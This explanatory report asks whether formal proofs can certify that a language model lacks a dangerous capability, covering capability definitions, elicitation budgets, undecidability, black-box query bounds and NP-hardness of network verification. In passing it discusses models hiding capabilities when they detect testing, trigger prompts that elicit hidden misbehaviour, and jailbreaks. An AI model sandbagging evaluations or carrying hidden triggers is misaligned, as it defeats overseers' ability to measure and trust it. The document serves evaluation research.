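# Can formal verification certify that a language model lacks a capability?

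## What formal verification proves, and what a language model computes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property on every input the statement covers. Engineers use it on circuits, programs and the protocols that keep networks of computers in agreement, and over the past decade researchers have extended it to neural networks. Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, are neural networks, so one can ask whether a proof could certify that a particular model lacks a capability. Lacking a capability means roughly that no permitted way of using the model would get it to succeed at some task, such as helping to design a weapon. The certificate would be a proof that other people can check, together with the assumptions it rests on.

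Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces proofs about programs to a little-known 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Turing split the program into single instructions, proved a small lemma about each, and combined the lemmas into a proof about the whole program. Most proofs about programs still use this method.

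### Specification, test and proof

Before anyone can prove that a routine sorts a list of numbers correctly, someone has to write down what "correct" means. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain exactly the numbers that went in. Without the second condition, a routine that returned 1, 2, 3 for every list of three numbers would count as correct. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), joins the two conditions in one formula: for all inputs x₁ … xₘ with outputs y₁ … yₘ, yᵢ ≤ yⱼ whenever i < j, and some reordering of the outputs gives back the inputs.

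A statement like this is a *specification*. It defines exactly which inputs are allowed (the precondition) and which outputs are acceptable (the postcondition). Its general form is "for every x in the set X, the output f(x) has the property ψ". An allowed input whose output lacks the property is a *counterexample*, and a single counterexample refutes the specification. The specification for sorting is easy to find because it only spells out what "sorting" means.

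*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the classic explanation of why testing a routine isn't enough to show that it is correct. Its example is a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, in a computer at Dijkstra's university. Trying all 2⁵⁴ multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would carry out a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which, so users needed every one to be right. Dijkstra concluded that sampling could never establish that the circuit was correct while it remained a black box, and that a convincing demonstration had to use its internal structure. The often-repeated remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence comes from this argument.

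The remark is a little too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, running it on all of them amounts to a proof. A test also shows whether the function is correct on the inputs it covers, but not on the others.

A proof covers only what its author has modelled. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) deals with consensus protocols, the rules by which several computers keep one agreed record although messages may reach them in different orders. Even extensive testing cannot establish that a protocol is safe under every possible order. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, can establish safety for every execution that a formal model of the protocol allows. Building the model and the proof often takes people several months, and in the paper an AI agent attempts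 both, aiming to prove safety properties that experts specified beforehand. When a proof attempt fails, the flaw may lie in the protocol or in the model of it. A successful proof about a wrong model is worse, because it looks like a guarantee but leaves the real protocol unproved.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists almost entirely of arithmetic, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple function. One common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights don't change after training, so the network as a whole is a fixed function from input numbers to output numbers.

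Bollig gives two networks of the same shape, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which always equals the larger input. The proof needs only two cases to cover infinitely many inputs. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the first term is x₁ − x₂ and the sum is x₁. Otherwise, the first term is zero and the sum is x₂.

The second network has untidy weights, like those that training produces. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it closely approximates the first network on these inputs. But it returns 10.853 for 10 and 0, an error about four times the largest of the other three, so someone who stopped after three tests would have underestimated how inaccurate it can be.

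A specification might require that, for all inputs between 0 and 10, the output be within 1 of the larger input. The network meets this specification. Its ReLU units divide the allowed inputs into three regions. In each region the network computes a linear formula, and a linear error is greatest at a corner. The largest error at any corner is 0.853, when the inputs are 10 and 0. If the tolerance were 0.5, that pair would be a counterexample.

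A *verifier* is a program that tries to do this work automatically. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), in practice it searches for a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Many verifiers are sound but not complete, so they can also return "unknown". People accept this because incomplete methods can handle much larger networks, as *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) notes. Soundness is essential for a claim that something dangerous is absent, because a false "proved" could put a dangerous model into use, while an "unknown" leaves an evaluator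 no worse off than before.

### From a network to a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Most current models are transformers, networks whose layers include *attention*. For each position in the text, attention takes a weighted average of information from other positions, giving more weight to those that score higher in a learned comparison with that position. A final step, softmax, turns the network's scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. Bollig knows of only a few works on verifying transformers.

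To write a whole answer, the software around the network runs it repeatedly. *AdaSD* (2025), a paper on speeding up this process, describes the usual loop, in which the software picks a token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in until the model produces a special end token. The software can always pick the most probable token or draw one at random from the distribution, often after adjusting the distribution to favour likely tokens. The probability of a complete answer is then the product of the probabilities at each step. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every possible text has some chance of appearing if the software samples from the unadjusted distribution. Taken literally, a claim that a model "never" writes a given text is therefore false for that way of sampling, and one has to say instead how improbable the text is.

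Proofs can still apply to a language model that samples its output randomly. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats a language model as a probability distribution paired with a sampling function that takes a random number as input. Once the random numbers and the lengths of input and output are fixed, generation is a deterministic function from one token sequence to another. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reaches the same result by treating the random seed as part of the input. A specification can then require a property to hold for every seed, or limit the share of seeds for which it fails.

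A language model also has a finite number of possible inputs, because its vocabulary is finite and its context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Trying them all is possible in principle but impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ different prompts that are just ten tokens long, while Dijkstra's hopeless case had fewer than 10¹⁷ inputs.

A network run repeatedly can also compute far more than it can in a single pass. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, proved that a language model run this way can carry out any algorithm, provided the text it works on may grow beyond the context window. For Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a publicly available model, they found a prompt under which it correctly executed all 1,857 rules of a simple universal computer, a machine that can run any program.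 They obtained a similar result for untrained networks with random weights, after training a separate code to translate symbols into and out of the networks. Whoever writes the input in these constructions also supplies the program, so the result does not show that an untrained network knows any chemistry. But what a model can be made to compute does depend heavily on which prompts are allowed, and Lewandowski and colleagues therefore recast the problem as one of finding a suitable prompt.

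A certificate would have to specify what it counts as the model. Mahran distinguishes the bare model, which its weights define, from the deployed system, which also includes the prompt template, the surrounding program, the tools and the method of picking tokens. Adding a search engine and a way to run code changes the deployed system, so a proof about the old system may not apply to the new one, but it leaves the bare model unchanged because the search results are just more input text. Further training changes the weights, so it produces a different function under either definition.

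### Asking for the specification

Most tasks people want neural networks to do lack a mathematical definition like the one for sorting. Albarghouthi gives the example of translating English to Hindi, which engineers train a network to do because nobody can define the task mathematically. Bollig similarly argues that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog rather than a cat, we would probably not need a network to tell them apart.

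Researchers have therefore mostly verified narrower properties. One is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input, such as slightly brightening a photograph, don't change the network's classification. Another concerns a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. One specification requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when the network's own aircraft is fast and an intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away. Writing such a specification requires someone who understands collision avoidance, and even an expert may miss cases. Albarghouthi and others argue that specifying a property is harder than verifying it.

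Verifying that "this model cannot help anyone design a weapon" would also require a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition has to list the allowed inputs, which could be every text that fits in the context window, in any language, over any number of turns, with or without tools. The postcondition has to separate outputs that help from outputs that do not. A few lines of code can check whether a list is in order, but whether a page of chemistry brings its reader closer to a weapon seems to depend on whether the chemistry is right, what the reader already knew, and what they could have looked up elsewhere. A verifier cannot start without such a specification, though perhaps someone can write one, or a narrower one that would still be worth having.

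People want a certificate despite these difficulties because the usual alternative, an evaluation, is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Evaluators give a model tasks and record how well it does them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) listed among the method's limits that models sometimes have capabilities researchers don't know about. Barnett and Thiergart went further in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), arguing that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. By October 2026, Mahran could call this a commonplace, adding that a report that a model can't do something deserves no more trust than the evaluators' attempts to draw the ability out.

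Suppose a model fails all 500 questions in a test about making a toxin. It may lack the knowledge, or the evaluators may have phrased the questions badly, left out a tool it needed or stopped training it one round too early. The model may also have understated what it can do. The score is zero in each case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes among its research priorities evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may hide harmful capabilities for that reason. Tests can find a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out, as Dijkstra said of bugs. A proof is attractive because it would also cover the prompts that nobody thought of trying.

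This report begins with what it means to say that a language model lacks a capability. It then covers theorems on how hard it is to prove that a capability is absent, theorems on tasks that certain models cannot do, and how verifiers have performed on actual networks. After that, it covers proofs that use a network's internal mechanism, bounds on the outputs of large models, experiments on hidden and removed capabilities, and the arguments that developers and evaluators rely on where they have no proof.

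## Is the absence of a capability a property that can be stated?

Some researchers define a capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol (e.g. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, 2026). On that definition, absence is easy to establish, because a model that fails the test lacks the capability. But this is too weak for a safety claim, since the same model might have passed a different test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probabilities a model gives to different completions may show that it can do a task even when it cannot answer in the format the test requires.

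### Building the definition

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use "model" for the network alone and count everything around it, including the wording of the prompt and the method of picking tokens, as background conditions. They think most people in machine learning already use an unstated definition, by which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions.

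A verifier would need a more precise version. Let M be the model and T the task, which may be a single question or many questions drawn from a stated distribution. The *judge* is the procedure that decides whether an output counts as success. An *elicitation* is any effort to make the model show what it can do, by prompts, examples, tools or further training. The *elicitation budget* R is the set of elicitations that the claim allows. For each elicitation e in R, let s(e) be the probability that the judge accepts the output, taking into account both the choice of question and the random choice of tokens. Then:

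- M has capability T at rate p within budget R if s(e) ≥ p for at least one e in R.
- M lacks capability T at rate p within budget R if s(e) < p for every e in R.

The second line is a specification. Its precondition is that e belongs to R, its postcondition is that s(e) is below p, and one successful elicitation is a counterexample. So the absence of a capability can be stated, but the statement means little until someone has chosen p, R and the judge.

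The rate p is there to exclude successes that come from luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof or a working virus, yet hardly anyone would say it is able to write them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 100-token text is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, far below any rate worth worrying about.

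How low p should be depends on the harm. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, a tiny one below which success is statistically impossible and a higher one above which the model solves the task reliably. A model between the two is unreliable, but it may still be dangerous, because someone who can recognise a success can keep trying and discard the failures. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. The budget should therefore include the number of attempts.

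### Four strengths of claim

Claims that a model lacks a capability differ most in what the budget allows. Suppose the task is to write code that breaks into a particular program, and the judge runs the code to see whether it gets in.

| The claim covers | What may vary | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | The random choice of tokens | Prompt, surrounding program, weights |
| All prompts | Also the prompt, up to the length of the context window | Surrounding program, weights |
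| All surrounding programs and tools | Also the number of calls to the model, the method of picking tokens, search engines and other software | Weights |
| All fine-tuning up to a limit | Also the weights, within a stated amount of data or computation | Architecture |

The claim in each row implies the claims above it, so a proof of the fine-tuning claim would prove all four. Finding one prompt that elicits the capability would refute all of them except the claim about a single prompt.

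Even the claim about one prompt takes some work to prove, because the model can continue the prompt in an enormous number of ways and the judge may accept many of them. The claim about all prompts also covers prompts that put worked examples before the question, and jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

Once the budget includes other programs, it is harder to tell what the model contributes. A program that ignored the model and downloaded a finished exploit would satisfy the definition. The budget has to exclude such programs, or evaluators have to check that the same program fails without the model.

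Fine-tuning produces a different model, so a claim about fine-tuning M covers every model that can be reached from M within the limit. With no limit, this would include every network with the same architecture, and M's own weights would no longer matter. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by how much computation the fine-tuning needs. If very little is enough, they count that as indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability. The experiments on hidden and removed capabilities test how little can be enough.

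Developers also put safeguards around models, such as filters that block harmful outputs. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare a filtered model to a wine glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, but the object under test has changed. Harding and Sharadin similarly conclude that a model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability and lacks it only in that deployment. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* (Vetter, 2019) distinguishes abilities, which are stable features of whoever has them, from opportunities, which the world provides. In these terms, a filter removes an opportunity and leaves the ability in place. A certificate for the filtered system may still be useful, but it would no longer apply if someone stole the weights and ran them without the filter.

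### Two arguments that an unlimited claim is empty

Suppose the budget allows every prompt that fits in the context window. Most chat models will repeat a text on request. If some output would satisfy the judge for a task, then a prompt can contain that output and an instruction to repeat it. The model repeats it, the judge accepts it, and so the model has the capability. By this reasoning, a model that can only copy is able to write out a cure for any disease that has one, provided the description fits in the context window. This is true even if nobody knows the cure, because a claim about all prompts includes those that nobody could write.

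The copying argument does not apply to a model that copies badly, and a model trained to refuse may decline to repeat certain texts. The argument also applies less directly when a task consists of many questions and the elicitor has to fix the method before seeing which one comes up. In adding two-digit numbers, for example, no single answer is right for every question. But the prompt could contain a table of all 8,100 sums, or the software that turns each question into a prompt could compute the sum and ask the model to repeat it. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a prompting strategy allows this, because it admits any function from questions to prompts. A budget should therefore limit the computation used to prepare a prompt as well as the prompt's length.

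Forbidding prompts that contain the answer would still allow prompts that contain a method. If a model can follow simple instructions one at a time, such as "if the symbol is 1, replace it with 0 and move left", it can carry out any program written in such instructions. The Llama model that Lewandowski and colleagues tested can do this. Given enough steps, such a model can complete any task that some program can solve if the prompt contains the program, even if the model has never seen the answer.

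The instruction-following argument has practical limits. A long computation doesn't fit in the context window, so a surrounding program has to store the text and feed it back in pieces. The argument therefore applies to models used with programs and tools rather than to single prompts. If a model gets each step right with a probability of 99.99% and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes 10,000 steps about 37% of the time and a million steps practically never. Someone also has to supply the program for the model to follow, which is easy for adding numbers, but nobody has a program that designs new drugs from a list of symptoms.

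These limits all concern time, memory, reliability and what the elicitor knows. Without them, any model that follows instructions well enough is like an ordinary laptop, which can run any program someone installs on it. The laptop "can" play chess at a high level, but that doesn't distinguish it from other laptops. A claim that such a model lacks a capability under every possible elicitation is false for almost any task, however little knowledge the model contains.

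### What it would do if it "tried"

Harding and Sharadin think the usual definition is wrong, and their reason also applies to the copying argument. In one of their examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add.

They therefore propose what they call a conditional analysis of model abilities. Roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". In their sense, a model "tries" to add when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at adding. They don't assume that models have intentions. More exactly, a model can add if there are background conditions in which, across the relevant questions, it reliably gets the sum right whenever it "tries" to add.

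They offer a behavioural test for "trying". An evaluator makes some changes to the input that matter to the task and some that don't. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, while replacing "+" with "plus" should not. The model that outputs 57 on command fails, because it still outputs 57 for 24 + 34. The evaluator discards outputs that fail and measures how often the rest are correct.

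Researchers already do something similar when they suspect that a high score is misleading. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. BERT relied largely on crude rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

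If this analysis dealt with both arguments for emptiness, there might be no need for a budget. It does help with copying, provided the evaluator alters the prompt itself. When software works out each sum and asks the model to repeat it, the model still answers correctly if the evaluator changes only the question. Inserting a wrong sum into the prompt, for instance, would show that the model is only repeating. But the analysis doesn't seem to help with instruction-following, because a model working through written rules for addition responds correctly to every change in the numbers. Harding and Sharadin accept that someone who gets every case right by a rule of thumb has the ability, and it is hard to see why written rules should be different.

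The test has other limits, most of which they acknowledge. For very specific tasks, and for some that depend on meaning, such as translation, every change to the input may matter, so there is nothing to hold constant. Behaviour alone also cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions, and they accept that evaluators may have to examine a model's internal workings to learn which explanation is best. The phrase "best explained by" is a serious difficulty for a verifier, which needs a precise condition to check. A verifier could check a fixed list of changes to the input, but the proof would then cover only those changes.

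A model that has learned to refuse perfectly is a harder case for their analysis. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between outputs, which makes harmful answers less likely. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training usually leaves the ability in place and changes only how often the model "tries". But suppose it worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. The analysis would then count it as able, even though intuitively the training has removed the ability.

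In reply, they point to an amendment from the philosophy of human action. Under it, a model has an ability only if some action is practically available to it and it would typically succeed at the task if it tried that action. They measure availability by the total probability of the outputs that would carry out the action. A perfect refuser gives those outputs almost no probability, so it lacks the ability on the amended analysis. The amendment thus brings back the rate p. The four strengths of claim can describe the same case without defining "able". The perfect refuser lacks the capability under all prompts, but it may regain it after a little fine-tuning.

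Voudouris and colleagues argue that capability is a disposition, like fragility, rather than a yes-or-no property. It consists in how the probability of success changes as a task gets harder. To measure arithmetic, they would vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, and plot the success rate against each. A claim of absence would then take the form "beyond this difficulty, success falls below p", which is more informative than "the model cannot do arithmetic". They also hope to extrapolate from measurements on harmless tasks to dangerous tasks with a similar structure. But they concede that nobody yet knows which features make a task hard for a language model, and an extrapolated curve would be evidence rather than proof.

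### Counting what the elicitor supplies

The analysis of "trying" doesn't remove the need for a budget, which can be measured in bits. A text of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V can take Vⁿ forms, so it carries at most n·log₂(V) bits of information. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries up to about 16.6 bits. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore carries up to about two kilobytes, and one of 128,000 tokens up to about 266 kilobytes.

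In at least one case, counting the possible prompts is enough to prove that a capability is absent. Suppose someone draws a random 256-bit key after a model's training has ended, and the task is to output that key. The software always picks the most probable token, so each prompt produces a single output. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys but only about 2¹⁶⁶ possible ten-token prompts. So for all but a fraction of about 2⁻⁹⁰ of the keys, no ten-token prompt makes the model output the key. The proof doesn't require examining the weights. A 16-token prompt can encode the whole key, so at that length the bound no longer excludes anything.

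Other kinds of help can be counted in bits the same way. Search results reach the model as tokens, so they count like the prompt. Someone who can recognize a correct answer and picks it out of 1,024 attempts adds up to 10 bits. A million tokens of fine-tuning data can carry up to 16.6 million bits, which is one reason the fine-tuning claim is so much stronger than the others. If all these sources supply only a little information and the model still produces a long, correct and unusual answer, the rest of the information must have come from the weights.

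The random key is a special case because the weights contain nothing about it. If a model learned a recipe in training, a prompt of a few words may be enough to bring it out, so an elicitation with a small budget in bits isn't necessarily weak. A short text can also add more capability than its length suggests. The rules for long multiplication, for example, fit on one page and work for numbers of any size. A claim about a real capability therefore has to account for what the weights already contain, which requires a verifier to analyse them. The theorems on proving absence address how hard this analysis is and whether it is always possible, even in principle.

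A budget could also limit the effort spent on finding a prompt. This would match the real threat better, since a prompt that nobody could find does no harm. But "every prompt that a skilled attacker could find in a month" is much harder to define than "every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens". A proof about all prompts of up to 1,000 tokens would include any of that length that the attacker could find. However, this broader claim may be false only because of prompts that no attacker would ever discover.

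### Who decides what counts as success

The judge for the break-in task is easy to build, because a program can run the code and check whether the break-in succeeds. But "help with making a weapon" has no complete formal definition. The judge could be a list of forbidden phrases, a panel of experts or another neural network, and the proof holds only relative to that choice. If the judge misses a harmful answer, the certificate can be valid even though the model gives that answer.

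Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, which studies guardrail classifiers, the networks that screen text going into or out of a language model. They wanted to prove that a classifier flags everything harmful, but found that "harmful" has no natural specification for text, so they built a definition from examples. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and, for each text, recorded the list of numbers the classifier computed just before its final step. They treated each list as a point, drew a box around the points, rotated to fit them tightly, and counted everything inside the box as harmful.

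The proof is then simple, because the classifier's last step is a weighted sum followed by an increasing function. The lowest score in the box therefore occurs at a corner that one can calculate directly. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. For all three classifiers that Kezins and colleagues trained, every box they tried contained points that the classifier would not flag.

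The implications for actual text are much less clear. A box around scattered points also contains a lot of empty space, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn the points that the classifier failed to flag back into sentences, so perhaps no text produces them. The boxes also left out many toxic texts. In a trial with the largest classifier, based on Llama-3.1-8B, a box built from 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of 100 others set aside for testing. A proof that the classifier flagged everything in that box would not have applied to most of the toxic texts it was supposed to cover.

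A judge that accepts every harmful output is enough to show that harmful help is absent, even if it also accepts some harmless outputs. If a model never produces anything the judge accepts, it never produces anything harmful. For example, the judge could accept any output that names a certain toxin, but this rule misses answers that describe the toxin without naming it, answers in code, and help spread over a dozen innocent-looking replies. Broadening the rule to catch these eventually makes it catch ordinary chemistry lessons too, and the claim of absence becomes false for any model worth using. Work on bounding the outputs of large models therefore starts with narrower judges that a program can run.

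### Uplift as an alternative target

A capability can also be defined by how much the model helps people, rather than by what it can produce. This measure, called uplift, is the difference between people's chance of succeeding at a task with the model and their chance without it, using books, search engines and whatever else they have. Copying an answer from the prompt provides no uplift, because the user already had the answer. Measuring uplift also avoids counting a fact from any school textbook as a dangerous capability.

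Uplift is closer to what people worry about, and it can't be inferred from what the model can do alone. Harding and Sharadin distinguish claims about models from claims about their users, and note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that cannot create it by itself. For example, the model might explain error messages while the programmers do the rest. So a valid proof that the model cannot write malware would not show that it gives no uplift.

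Uplift is even harder to specify. Voudouris and colleagues point out that the result of an uplift study depends even more on the people than on the AI system. Team size, motivation and knowledge of jailbreaks all affect the result, and sorting people by skill does not remove the problem. A formal proof would need a mathematical model of what people know and how they would use each answer, and nobody has one. Uplift from an old model also falls when a better textbook or a more helpful rival model appears, even though the old model's weights have not changed. Studies with volunteers can estimate uplift for a particular group at a particular time, but for the most dangerous tasks, researchers cannot ethically let anyone complete the attempt.

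## What theorems say about the difficulty of proving absence

Even with a precise specification, a verifier may be unable to determine whether a model meets it. Some authors argue that determining this is impossible in principle for AI systems, and they usually rely on a theorem about computer programs that Henry Rice proved in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. "Never outputs a working virus" is a property of this kind.

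Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove similar results for agents, by which they mean language models that can run programs on a computer. Suppose an algorithm predicts, for any agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. Someone could then build an agent that applies the algorithm to its own description. If the prediction is "dangerous", the agent runs something harmless, and if the prediction is "safe", it runs the dangerous program, so the prediction is wrong either way. In another construction, the agent runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will run the dangerous program requires predicting whether the harmless one will finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for all programs.

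*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify alignment (roughly, that a system does what people intend) over an infinite range of inputs.

### Why Rice's theorem does not settle the matter

Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory and running time. Lewandowski and colleagues showed that a language model can match such programs if its text can grow without limit. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for transformers with ordinary softmax attention that use the text they write, called a chain of thought, as working memory.

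A deployed model has a limited context window and output length, so it has finitely many possible inputs and every run ends within a known number of steps. In principle, a verifier could run the model on every input and use a program to check each result. Any property that can be checked this way is therefore decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer. Franco and Gershenson accept this. They describe language models as finite objects and attribute undecidability to the computer attached to them. They find that safety becomes decidable again for agents with limits on context, stored values and running time.

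Even for unlimited programs, Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works on all of them, not a proof about a particular one. Turing proved that his factorial program always stops, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

There are far too many possible prompts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had tested a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang, they would have tested fewer than 10¹¹⁶ in total. Prompts can also be much longer than 1,000 tokens, and a window of 128,000 tokens allows 10⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. Decidability therefore has little practical value unless a verifier can do much better than testing every prompt.

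### A verifier that sees only outputs

A black-box verifier chooses prompts and reads the model's answers. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) state in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that any sound verifier of this kind needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of allowed inputs.

A verifier that judges a model only by its answers must try all N allowed prompts to prove that none of them produces a harmful answer. Suppose it reports "proved" after N − 1 prompts have produced only harmless answers. A second model could give the same answers to those prompts but a harmful answer to the remaining one. The verifier would get the same results and report "proved" again, this time falsely, so it isn't sound. Choosing prompts at random doesn't help much, since q different prompts include the harmful one with a probability of only q/N.

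A 1,000-token trigger takes up about two kilobytes and the weights of a large model take up many gigabytes, so a real network has plenty of room to store one. This weakens the objection that the second model is an arbitrary function that perhaps no real network computes.

The bound is less severe if the harmful behaviour appears on a sizeable share of prompts. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that misbehaves only on trigger prompts, which make up a share ε of those an evaluator samples. To find at least one trigger with probability 1 − η, the evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε samples. For example, if one prompt in a million is a trigger, the evaluator needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of finding one. Srivastava also shows that choosing each prompt based on earlier answers need not help. If the triggers are scattered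 in a suitably random way, the chance of finding any of them in m queries is at most mε.

Triggers that are rare in testing may be common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a model that was tested on hardly any toxic messages, but some of whose users write little else. Suppose triggers make up one in a million test prompts and one in ten real ones, and the model always misbehaves on them. After 100,000 tests, even the best estimate of how often the model misbehaves in use has a worst-case expected error of more than two percentage points.

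These bounds apply only to a verifier that cannot look inside the network. Dijkstra proposed using the multiplication circuit's structure to verify it, and a verifier that reads a network's weights can try the same approach.

### From a logic puzzle to a network

Reading the weights doesn't make the problem easy in general. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017) considered networks of ReLU units with simple constraints on the inputs and outputs. They argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether any allowed input produces an output in a given range, such as an unsafe range.

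NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short *witness*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

To show that network verification is this hard, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into networks. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether the letters can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

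1. Each letter becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. "Not C" becomes 1 − C.
3. Each clause becomes one ReLU unit. If the three values in the clause add up to s, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s). The result is 0 if all three values are 0, and 1 otherwise.
4. The output is the sum of the results for all the clauses.

For a formula with n clauses, the network's output can reach n only if every clause is true. So a verifier that can determine whether the network ever outputs n can also determine whether the formula has a solution.

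One complication is that a network's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added small networks meant to allow only values very near 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that these also allow intermediate values. Their replacement computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ for each input x and requires the result to be zero, which happens only when x is exactly 0 or 1. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with a single layer and a single output.

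Their repair of the other half of the proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Katz and colleagues had used the input as the witness, but real-valued inputs might have too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange used a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, the network computes a linear function, and a standard method quickly checks whether any input meets the constraints. The hard part is choosing among the lists, because n units allow up to 2ⁿ of them. If the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

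### Witnesses and proofs

A short witness is usually enough to prove that a model has a capability. For example, someone who has found a prompt that gets a model to write working malware can share it, and anyone with access to the model can run it. If the model samples its output, they may have to run the prompt many times to estimate the success rate, but this still takes little compute.

Proving absence means proving that the answer to "Can some input make the network produce the forbidden output?" is no. Questions whose "no" answers all have short proofs form the class coNP. Whether NP and coNP are the same is an open problem, but most researchers think they differ. If they do, some ReLU networks never produce the forbidden output but have no short proof of this. For example, a network built from a 3-SAT formula with no solution never outputs n, so short proofs for all such networks would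 give short proofs that the formulas have no solution. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs in general. A branch-and-bound verifier, which splits the problem into cases and settles each one, does produce a proof, but the proof may have to list exponentially many cases.

Formal proofs could in principle supply the upper bounds on capability that Barnett and Thiergart found missing from evaluations. But proving that a capability is absent may be far harder than refuting that claim. A one-page prompt that elicits the capability would be enough to refute it, while a proof could be too long for any computer to store.

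### Transformers

ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs are simpler than transformers, which read texts of varying length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether an algorithm can decide if a given encoder accepts any text. An encoder here is a transformer that reads a text and returns a single value, as a guardrail classifier does. If "accept" means that the encoder detects a forbidden behaviour, proving absence means proving that it accepts no text.

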